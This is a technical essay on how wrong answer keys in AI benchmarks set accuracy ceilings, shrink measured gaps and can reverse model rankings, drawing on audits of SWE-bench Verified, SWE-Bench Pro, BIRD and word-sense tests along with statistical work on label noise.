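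Specialists typically agree 82–88% of the time on whether an EEG, a recording of brain activity, is normal. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports models that scored above this level on one standard dataset. It suggests this is because a single team labelled the dataset, and a model can learn to reproduce that team's judgement. The model could also learn the team's consistent mistakes, so its higher score does not establish that it reads EEGs better than specialists do.

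Agreement between annotators is still informative. *SemClinBr*, which describes a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier view that agreement indicates how hard a task is. Agreement also sets a minimum on the annotators' errors. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2016) uses a formula that counts the annotators in the minority on each item, because at least that many must be wrong whichever side is right. If three people answer ten yes-or-no questions and split two to one on three of them, at least 3 of their 30 answers are wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement can also give an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy.

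Neither result gives the ceiling, because the key is not the same as the annotators' individual answers. If a majority vote sets the key in the example, the majority may be right on all three split questions or wrong on all three. The annotators may also have made the same mistake on some of the seven questions they agreed on.

### Irreducible error and saturation

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes because the question does not settle the answer. Suppose 70 of every 100 readers would call a message angry, and the answer key records the opinion of one reader chosen at random. No system can expect to match the key on more than 70% of such messages. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates such limits for emotion labels using Fano's inequality, which converts the uncertainty left in a label once the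 input is known into a minimum error rate.

An editor can correct wrong answer keys and raise the ceiling, but correcting keys doesn't resolve honest disagreement among readers. Wrong keys can also follow a pattern that a system can learn, such as always dating "last Saturday" one day late. Unlike irreducible error, which limits every predictor, wrong keys limit only a solver that gives correct answers.

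A benchmark is saturated when the best scores have nearly stopped rising or lie too close together to separate the best models. A benchmark can saturate far below its accuracy ceiling if models all fail the same hard but sound questions. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Scores can also rise quickly on a badly flawed benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with longer tasks, the best score went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although roughly 30% of the tasks are broken.

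### Why a score can exceed the ceiling

Imagine two solvers that take LoCoMo under a strict grader. The first always answers correctly, and the second has a copy of the key and understands nothing. The first scores 93.57% and the second scores 100%. The ceiling restricts what correct answers can earn, and a model can pass it by matching enough wrong keys to make up for its errors on sound items. From the score formula, *s* is greater than 1 − *e* when

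*e*·*w* > (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)

How hard it is to score above the ceiling depends mostly on *e*, the share of wrong keys. A system that gets 95% of LoCoMo's sound questions right would have to match about 73% of the wrong keys to do so. That would be hard to explain without a lenient grader or some exposure to the key. If a quarter of a benchmark's keys were wrong, the same system would need to match only 15% of them. Two OpenAI audits provide real examples of both situations.

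### SWE-bench Verified, just below its ceiling

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 82 (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests require details of the code that the task does not specify. In another 26, they check for features that the description leaves out. One of these is based on a change to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one of the bugs the tests check. The other seven tasks have miscellaneous faults.

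The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so the ceiling is 83.6% if the other 362 tasks are sound. That seems a fair approximation, because o3 solved those tasks consistently, which means their tests accept at least one natural solution. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or 96.8% of the ceiling, which suggests that the best model had solved nearly every sound task.

That calculation assumes that the model passed none of the flawed tasks, which is probably false. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, *w* was 38%. A model that passed the same number of flawed tasks and scored 80.9% overall would have solved about 374 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. It would have failed about 11% of the sound tasks, more than three times the 3% from the first calculation. A score close to the ceiling is therefore poor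 evidence that a model has little room to improve.

OpenAI traced at least one of these passes to the model's training. A task from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

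OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. Reciting a fix when asked is different from using it to solve a task, but OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it.

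### SWE-Bench Pro, with scores above its apparent ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents examined each task in its code repository and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

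Some of the broken tasks are loose, meaning that their tests cover too little of the requested feature and so accept incomplete solutions. These tasks can raise scores, but they don't lower the ceiling, because a correct solution still passes them. If every broken task did lower the ceiling, it would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers', both far below the best score of 80.3%.

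| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Ceiling if all of them count | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Ceiling without those tasks | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best score minus that ceiling | 3.6 points | 4.9 points |

Leaving out the loose tasks removes most of the disagreement between the two reviews, whose ceilings now differ by little more than a point. The correction is approximate because the engineers often gave a task several labels, and a task's tests can be too weak in one respect and too strict in another. Such tasks would lower the ceiling again, as would any tasks with wrong keys among the 445 that the filter did not flag and nobody reviewed.

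The best score is still above the ceiling, so the model that achieved it must have passed some tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. Even if it passed every other task, it passed at least 26 of the 170 wrong-key tasks on the agents' count, or 36 of 180 on the engineers'. If it passed 90% of the others, which is more realistic, it passed about half of the wrong-key tasks on either count.

Part of the explanation may be that the ceiling is too low. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests enforce a requirement that the prompt omits and a solver could not reasonably infer. It says overly strict tests reject many correct solutions, so some may still pass. These tasks are the ambiguous items from the start of this section, on which an always-right solver sometimes matches the key. If such a solver passed half of the wrong-key tasks, the ceiling would be about 88%, and a score of 80.3%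 would need no special explanation.

A model can also do better than chance at guessing hidden details, because programmers follow conventions. A model that has read a lot of code may pick the same function name as the original developer because it is the obvious one. OpenAI's agents could inspect the surrounding code and were supposed to set aside any ambiguity that a developer could resolve that way. The easiest guesses should therefore not be in the count, so a pass rate of one half looks high for guessing alone.

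Finally, the models may have seen the solutions in training. The evidence for this is weaker than it was for SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on SWE-Bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. However, remembering a single name, such as `edit_only`, can be enough to pass. The test also cannot rule out exposure in models released after it.

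Guessing and memory probably both contributed, but the overall score is not enough to tell how much each did. The difference matters because a good guess reflects some knowledge of how programmers work, while a remembered fix may not carry over to a new project. Tasks built from code written after a model's training data ends would help separate the two. If the model passed broken tasks as often on the newer code as on older code, memory could not be the main explanation.

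## What a ceiling does to the gap and the order between two models

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so the difference between two scores usually matters more than either score. Suppose model A answers a share *c_A* of the sound questions correctly and matches the wrong keys at the rate *w_A*, and model B does so at *c_B* and *w_B*. Applying the single-model formula to each and subtracting gives the measured gap:

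*s_A* − *s_B* = (1 − *e*)(*c_A* − *c_B*) + *e*(*w_A* − *w_B*)

The term with *c* is the true gap multiplied by the share of questions with correct keys. The term with *w* depends on how often each model matches the wrong keys, and it can help either model. For example, A might get 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and B 80% on a benchmark where 10% of the keys are wrong. If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the measured lead is 9 points instead of 10. If B matches them 30 percentage points more often than A, the measured lead is 6 points.

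The formula also shows why an error rate should not be compared directly with a gap. A 2-point lead can be meaningful even when 6% of the keys are wrong, because all the models face the same wrong keys and most of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. There would be more reason to doubt the lead if each model faced its own set of wrong keys.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025) measured how much of the error from wrong keys cancels when two models are scored against the same keys. One of its tasks asks how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The keys for this task come from running the programs, and they agree with human annotators 84% of the time. The benchmark's makers repeatedly corrupted about 15% of the keys and re-scored the models. The difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points when both were scored against the same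 corrupted keys, and 1.52 points when each had its own random set.

### How much random mistakes shrink the gap

The simplest case is a multiple-choice test with *k* options and random errors in the answer key. An easy question is as likely to have a wrong key as a hard one, and when the key is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 incorrect options. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this uniform or symmetric noise.

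A model can then match a wrong key only by making the same mistake. It answers incorrectly with probability 1 − *c*, and its answer is the stored one with probability 1/(*k* − 1), so *w* = (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). Putting this into the formula for the gap gives

*s_A* − *s_B* = (1 − *e*·*k*/(*k* − 1)) × (*c_A* − *c_B*)

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) derived the two-option version, in which the factor is 1 − 2*e*. Toner and Storkey gave the general version in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) and tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, with 36% of the labels changed at random. With ten possible digits the factor is 0.6, so each point of real improvement should add 0.6 points to the measured accuracy. The results matched this prediction almost exactly during training.

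The factor is smaller than 1 − *e* because the worse model makes more mistakes, so more of its wrong answers happen to match wrong keys. The effect is strongest with two options, where every wrong answer to an item with a wrong key is marked correct. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. With four options it would be 8.7. On a two-option test with half its keys wrong, the factor is zero and the scores cannot distinguish between any two models.

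Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap δ between two models that answer the same questions. In simplified form it is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × *V* / δ²

*V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. The *z* values depend on the rates of false alarms and missed differences the researcher will accept. In Miller's example, *V* is 1/9 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so detecting a real 3-point gap 80% of the time requires 969 questions. Because δ is squared, if the gap shrinks to *f* times its size, detecting it takes about 1/*f*² times as many questions. The table applies this to a true gap of 3 points when 10% of the keys are wrong.

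| Answer format | Factor | Measured gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any format, no wrong keys | 1 | 3.0 points | 969 |
| Two options | 0.80 | 2.4 points | 1,514 |
| Four options | 0.867 | 2.6 points | 1,290 |
| Ten options | 0.889 | 2.7 points | 1,226 |
| Free answers | 0.90 | 2.7 points | 1,196 |

So if 10% of the keys are wrong, the number of questions needed can rise by more than half. At 20%, the two-option test would need about 2,700 questions. These figures are approximate because wrong keys also change *V*. With two options the change is negligible, since exactly one model matches the key whenever the two choose differently. With more options, a wrong key can cause both models to be marked wrong when one would have scored. That lowers *V* and makes the increase somewhat smaller than the table shows.

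### Progress that looks smaller than it is

Wrong keys also distort comparisons between two versions of the same model. LoCoMo's ceiling is 93.57% under a strict grader, so correct answers can't earn the other 6.43 points. If a memory system improves from 90% to 92%, its apparent error rate falls from 10% to 8%, a cut of 20%. Excluding those 6.43 points, the errors it could fix fall from 3.57 points to 1.57, a cut of 56%.

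The 56% cut in errors assumes that the system never matches a wrong key. If it matches 30% of them both before and after the improvement, it starts with more errors on the sound questions than its score suggests, and the cut is 36%. LoCoMo's real match rate could well be around 30%, since the usual grader accepts many wrong answers. A system that got no better on the sound questions but matched the wrong keys 31 percentage points more often would also gain 2 points.

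### When the worse model scores higher

A rank reversal occurs when B's extra matches with wrong keys outweigh A's lead on the sound questions:

*e*(*w_B* − *w_A*) > (1 − *e*)(*c_A* − *c_B*)

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and model A gets 90% of the questions with correct keys right while model B gets 86%. A's lead on those questions gives it 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 more points overall, so B overtakes A only if its match rate on the wrong keys is more than 16 percentage points higher. If A matches 10% of the wrong keys and B matches 30%, A scores 74.0% overall and B scores 74.8%.

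Random mistakes would not produce a difference of that size. On a four-option test, A would match 3.3% of the wrong keys and B 4.7%. Under uniform noise, the better model keeps the higher expected score as long as the share of wrong keys is below (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* options, which is 75% for four. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform noise is the only kind that guarantees the top scorer is the best model for every set of models and questions. Other kinds may still preserve the order, for example if mistakes cluster on some questions but are uncorrelated with the models' answers.

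They also give a case in which the model with the best score is not the most accurate. They trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests, on data with 42% pairwise label errors, in which one class is mistaken for one particular other class. They then scored trees of different depths on labels with the same kind of error. The tree with the best score had a true accuracy 18% below that of the most accurate tree. Deeper trees can learn the mistakes along with the real pattern, which raises their scores on labels that contain the same kind of mistakes.

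A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that the pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number. In the simulation, an AI annotator reads patients' notes for side effects in a drug trial, but the statistics are similar to those of a benchmark with wrong gold answers. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. An annotator that made random mistakes on 15% of the notes produced an estimate of 0.62, which is ordinary shrinkage. Two others were about 94% accurate, but their mistakes depended on which treatment a patient had received, and they produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

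Models with similar scores can make quite different mistakes. Yang and Wang compared answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions. The rate of disagreement puts a rough limit on reversals. When two models give the same answer, either both match the key or neither does, so *w_B* − *w_A* cannot exceed the share of wrong-key items on which they differ. The table is based on the assumption that they differ as often on wrong-key items as on MMLU-Pro.

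| Share of wrong keys | Extra matches B needs per point of A's true lead | Largest lead B can overturn if the models differ on 16% of items | The same, if they differ on 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (the minimum found in MMLU) | 47 points | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 6.43% (LoCoMo) | 15 points | 1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 4.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 42.5% (FOLIO) | 1.4 points | 11.8 points | 28.1 points |

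The gap reaches these limits only if B matches the wrong key every time the two models differ on a wrong-key item, and A never does. Most real cases should therefore fall well short of them, unless models disagree much more on wrong-key items than on others. On a benchmark with 2% wrong keys, the errors may reverse a lead of half a point but cannot reverse a lead of several points.

*BigO(Bench)* shows how one model can have a higher *w* than another. One of its tests moved 11.5% of the keys for memory use one step lower. Llama 4 Scout was the weakest of the twelve models on this task, and 59.7% of its wrong answers were one step too low, compared with 40.9% for the strongest model, Qwen3 32B. The changed keys raised Scout's score by 5% of its value and lowered Qwen3's by 6.7%, which cut the gap between them from 10.3 points to about 5.2. These two models kept their order, but 9 of the 66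 pairs of models swapped places. The paper advises more caution about the ranking on this task than on the others. In its other tests at error rates the paper treats as realistic, no more than three pairs swapped.

A real reversal appears in a test where a system must choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored each system's fixed answers to 4,861 items against three successive versions of the answer key.

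| System | Original key | 2022 revision | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, trained for this task | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |

SANDWiCH led by 1.2 points on the original key and trailed by 10.4 on the last key. The 2026 revision changed the gold answers to 211 items (4.3%). The scores imply that on those items GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by about 88 points and SANDWiCH's fell by about 21. Philippov and colleagues conclude that supervised systems, which learn from older hand-labelled text, still share many of the errors in the test.

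The size of the final gap may depend on the panel that chose which items the three lexicographers would review in 2026. That panel was built around GPT-5.5, so errors that GPT-5.5 shares with the key were unlikely to be found. The reversal does not depend on the panel, because GPT-5.5 already led by 5.7 points on the 2022 revision, which predates the model.

### Wrong keys and chance

Scores also differ by luck, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Miller treats the questions as a random sample and gives the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of about 92% on 1,540 questions, this is 0.69 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.98 points. Two equally good systems will therefore score within about 1.9 points of each other in 95%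 of comparisons.

That figure is too large when both systems answer the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. The range then depends only on the questions where their marks differ. If the marks differ on 6% of the 1,540 questions, the range is about 1.2 points. But LoCoMo's questions come from only ten conversations, and questions about the same conversation are not independent. Miller found that accounting for such clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The true range for LoCoMo could therefore be wider than 1.9 points.

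Adding questions reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't remove the effect of wrong keys if the new questions come from the same flawed process. In the example with 20% wrong keys, B would still lead A by 0.8 points on a million questions, and the lead would look more certain. Repeating the test doesn't remove the effect either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement in an agent, with 80% power, takes nine runs of each agent. Those runs average out the agent's own variability, but they are all graded against the same wrong keys.

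Many published rankings have gaps too small to show which model is better, even if every gold answer is right. *PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark in twelve languages, puts the smallest detectable gap at about 3.42 × √(*d*/*n*) with a strict 1% threshold for false alarms, where *d* is the share of items on which two systems differ and *n* is the number of items. For 322 items and systems that differ on 3.6% of them, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the top five systems are within 2.8 points of one another. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Correcting the key does not settle every ranking either. On the 2026 revision of the word-sense test, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from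 −0.14 to +0.95.

A leaderboard adds a further bias, known as the winner's curse, because the top model is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. They then rescaled this difference to the full number of tasks to estimate the expected inflation of the top score.

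The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and were above 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, more than one model was in the leading tier, a group of models whose plausible ranks overlap. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models were in the leading tier. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and re-scoring the winner on the other half. On average, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

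In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%, and 13 entries share the leading tier. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

These corrections account only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Xu and colleagues accept each pass or fail as given, although OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are flawed. Wrong keys create a similar selection effect. Among many models that are equally good on the sound tasks, the one that best matches the wrong keys will tend to come first. Resampling cannot reveal this, because the same wrong keys turn up in every subset.

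### Dividing a score by the ceiling

A natural remedy is to divide each score by the ceiling, so that a solver that is always right gets 100%. Applied to the single-model formula, this gives

*s*/(1 − *e*) = *c* + *e*·*w*/(1 − *e*)

The result equals the true accuracy *c* only if *w* is zero. The gap between two models comes out as

(*c_A* − *c_B*) + *e*(*w_A* − *w_B*)/(1 − *e*)

Dividing by the ceiling therefore corrects the gap if *w* is near zero for both models. It also does so if *w* is the same for both, but nobody can know that without checking the wrong-key items. In the reversal example, dividing by the 80% ceiling turns A's 74.0% into 92.5% and B's 74.8% into 93.5%, while the true figures are 90% and 86%. Both results are too high, and B still leads because dividing two scores by the same number never changes their order. Dividing also enlarges chance differences in the same proportion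 as real ones.

*w* is most likely to be near zero when answers are free text or code, the grader is strict and the models have not seen the key. It is often higher when there are few options. Even when mistakes are purely random, the gap on a two-option test with 10% wrong keys is only 0.80/0.90, or 89%, of its true size after the division. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that 13% of one model's original successes on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are hard to classify, were matches with wrong keys and disappeared when the labels were corrected. A result above 100% is a clear sign that the method has failed. For example, SWE-Bench Pro's best score gives 106% with the ceiling from the engineers' review.

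The choice of method for correcting a score matters less when the ceiling is high. *TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether a model can tell that a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. It estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct, based on 197 clips that one listener checked. Its best model scores 86.13%. Dividing that score by the ceiling gives 88.7%, while the formula for random label mistakes with two options gives 88.4%. Either way, the model has about 11 points to gain, and *TamilEOT* concludes that label quality does not yet limit the model.

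### Averages across benchmarks

Many leaderboards average scores from several benchmarks. A plain average gives less influence to a benchmark with many wrong keys, because the wrong keys shrink the measured gaps between models. Suppose one benchmark has a ceiling of 98%, another has FOLIO's 57.5%, and no model gives an answer that matches a wrong key on either. Model A is truly 8 points better on the second benchmark, and model B is truly 5 points better on the first. A should lead the average by 1.5 points. The measured gaps are 4.6 points for A and 4.9 for B, so B leads the average by 0.15 points, even though each benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

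Dividing each score by its own ceiling would fix this example, because *w* is zero in both benchmarks. It would not make gaps comparable between benchmarks with different answer formats. A two-option test and a free-answer test may both have 10% wrong keys, and so a ceiling of 90%, yet random mistakes shrink gaps to 80% of their true size on the two-option test and 90% on the free-answer test.

*AI Cartography* (2026) compared AI models' reported leaderboard positions with positions from a statistical model that estimates general ability and gives more weight to more precise measurements. The two orders were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Only one of the models in the leading 1% stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top tenth. The statistical model adjusts for noise of every kind, so wrong answer keys may account for only a small part of the change.

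## Do rankings survive wrong answers in the key?

Someone who uses a benchmark to choose between two models may not need accurate scores, as long as the better model comes first. A rank reversal requires the worse model to match the wrong keys much more often than the better one does. Some researchers think this seldom happens, so that a ranking can tolerate many wrong gold answers. Their argument has three premises:

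1. Wrong keys fall independently of what the models answer, so they favour neither model.
2. Each key is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The benchmark has enough questions for luck to average out.

The order of two models depends only on the questions where one matches the key and the other doesn't. If most keys are right and the errors favour neither model, the better model on average matches the key on more of those questions. On a long enough test, that lead exceeds the random variation, so the better model tends to come first.

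### One label each on more questions

The best theoretical support for this view comes from *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which compares two ways to spend a fixed labeling budget. A benchmark maker can pay several people to label each item and use the majority vote as the key, or pay for one label per item and cover several times as many items. *Don't Label Twice* proves that with a large enough budget, one label per item is more likely to rank the better of two models first.

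The proof concerns questions with two possible answers. The better model's true lead is ε, and each label is right with probability *q*. On an item that only the better model answers correctly, that model gets the mark if the label is right, and the worse model gets it if the label is wrong, so the item adds an average of 2*q* − 1 to the better model's measured lead. An item that only the worse model answers correctly subtracts the same amount on average. The expected measured lead is therefore (2*q* − 1)ε, which is positive whenever labels are right more than half the time. With *q* = 1 − *e*, this is the same shrinkage as for random errors on a two-option test.

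In one example, two models are right on 81% and 80% of items, labels are right 80% of the time, and the budget is 1,500 labels. If the models' mistakes are independent and each of 1,500 items gets one label, the better model is right where the other is wrong on about 243 items, and the reverse happens on about 228. Wrong labels cut the better model's average lead from 15 items to 9, and it comes first about 65% of the time. With three labels on each of 500 items, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but the average lead is only 4 items and the better model comes first about 61% of the time. Even with perfect labels on all 1,500 items, it would come first only 75% of the time, because a one-point lead is hard to detect on a test of that size.

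In this example, voting over three labels per item makes the expected gap about 1.3 times as large, but using a third as many items makes the chance error in the gap about 1.7 times as large. Voting over three labels never makes the gap more than 1.5 times as large, so labeling three times as many items once each always gives a more reliable comparison.

The theorem allows label errors to be related to the models' errors, within limits. Its assumptions are:

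- Items are independent draws with two possible answers, and "correct" means the answer that a majority of all potential annotators would give.
- On every item, a random annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on those that only the worse model gets right.
- Differences in label accuracy from item to item do not weaken majority votes disproportionately on the items that only the worse model gets right.
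- The budget is large enough, and finding extra unlabelled items costs little.

Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for budgets of any size. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception beyond rounding error.

The crucial assumption, a weaker version of independence, is that labels are equally accurate on the items only one model gets right and the items only the other gets right. Suppose that only the better model is right on 12% of items and only the worse model on 10%, so the true lead is 2 points. If labels are 80% accurate on the first group and 95% accurate on the second, the worse model appears to lead by 1.8 points. Three labels per item would cut that false lead to about 0.4 points, and five would put the better model ahead by about 0.6. Extra labels per item can therefore correct the ranking, while extra questions would only make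 the wrong ranking look more certain.

Dorner and Hardt note that this could happen if the worse model trained on part of the test set. They also argue that the assumption is natural, because the questions only the weak model gets right tend to be hard ones it guessed correctly, and annotators err on hard questions too. The opposite pattern is plausible when the strong model is more accurate than the annotators. The questions only the strong model gets right are then the hard ones, which annotators are most likely to have mislabelled. On a two-option test, each such mistake gives the mark to the weaker model. So a benchmark with 95% correct keys can still misrank two models if most of the errors fall on the few questions that separate them.

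The theorem also defines "correct" as the answer most annotators would give, so if most of them believe that imports reduce GDP, that mistaken answer counts as correct. Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of more than two answers, which includes most tests of language models. They don't recommend single labels for measuring a model's exact accuracy.

Under the result's assumptions, 1,500 items are enough to pick the best of more than 17 models with 95% confidence, even with a quarter of the labels wrong, if the best model is right 85% of the time and the others no more than 75%.

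### ImageNot

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, was central to progress in image recognition during the 2010s. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the same models would have ranked in the same order on a very different and much noisier collection. They chose 1,000 categories that do not appear in ImageNet and collected 1,000 pictures for each from a huge set of captioned web images. A program, rather than a person, assigned each picture to a category because its caption resembled the category's dictionary definition. ImageNet's makers, by contrast, paid people to verify the pictures, and measured 99.7% precision on a sample of 80 categories.

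Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine neural network designs from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to designs from the 2020s. They gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance, to avoid adjusting a network until it reached its expected rank. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best network scored about 1.5 times as high as the worst on both. The score formula predicts this when models almost never match wrong labels. With 1,000 categories, a mistaken answer rarely coincides with a random mistaken label, so *w* is close to zero and every score is multiplied by the same number, which preserves the order and the ratios. The multiplier here is about 0.7, but this is not an estimate of ImageNot's label accuracy, because its pictures are also more varied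 and the networks had less tuning.

Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that clean labels may not be necessary to measure progress, but their conditions were favourable. ImageNot's test set has 100,000 pictures, so chance moves a score of 60% by only about 0.15 points. The nine designs were also milestones spread over a decade, with neighbours an average of 3.5 points apart on ImageNet. On the smaller CIFAR-10 test, the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped. Salaudeen and Hardt caution against extending the result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring what a model can do.

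Language models also differ from ImageNot's networks, which were trained only on ImageNot. A language model has been trained on much of the web before it is tested, so it may have learned the same misconceptions the annotators held, or the answer key itself.

Philippov and colleagues cite an older warning in the opposite direction from Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. They found that on corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the originally mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent. Larger networks had learned more of the systematic mistakes. ResNet-50 still won on the test set as it stood, so the reversal was hypothetical.

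### Text-to-SQL, where the order changed

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and a text-to-SQL benchmark tests whether a system can turn an English question into a working query. The answer key stores a query for each question. For BIRD, the most heavily used of these benchmarks, the grader runs the system's query and the stored query on the database and compares the results.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose stored queries are public. An AI agent checked each item, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%), despite earlier checks on both benchmarks. Two annotators had worked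 independently on BIRD's items before an expert review, and Spider's makers had corrected 45% of their examples in one round of validation and 5% in another.

The errors often have simple causes. One Spider query swaps latitude and longitude. A BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the stored query also counts kindergarten because a note given to systems as part of the question equates those grades with "K-12". A system that follows the note therefore matches the wrong key, while one that correctly excludes kindergarten does not.

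The error rates are higher than the share of wrong keys because Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions. Of the 263 faulty BIRD items, 78 had ambiguous questions, and some of these had other problems too. In a separate random sample of 100 questions from the full development set, they corrected 48 items and changed the stored query in 41.

They then ran all 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, on both the original and the corrected versions of these 100 questions. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. Agents moved by up to nine places in the ranking.

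| Agent | Place on original questions | Place on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |

GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by 3%, because the other agents that improved gained 21% on average. Agents moved five places on average, close to the 5.3 expected if all 16 were shuffled at random.

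Jin and Zhu measured the change in rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions was 0.32. To check the sample, they also compared the ranking on the 100 original questions with the ranking on the full development set, and the correlation was 0.85.

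The clearest way that errors in the key distort scores is through a missing DISTINCT. In SQL, COUNT counts rows, so a patient with three test results is counted three times unless the query adds DISTINCT. The annotators had left out a necessary DISTINCT in five of the 12 questions where CHESS went from wrong to right after a change to the stored query alone. SFT CodeS-15B, an open model trained for text-to-SQL, made the same omission on two of these five and lost both marks when the key was corrected. Correcting those two questions alone moved the gap between the two agents by four points.

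#### How much the keys explain

With only 100 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 9 points between two agents whose marks differ on 20 of them. Sampling is unlikely to explain everything, because the ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the full ranking before correction. But there are also only 16 agents. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.32 after correction, and 0.6 to 0.95 for the one of 0.85. The corrections probably reordered the agents, but it is uncertain how much.

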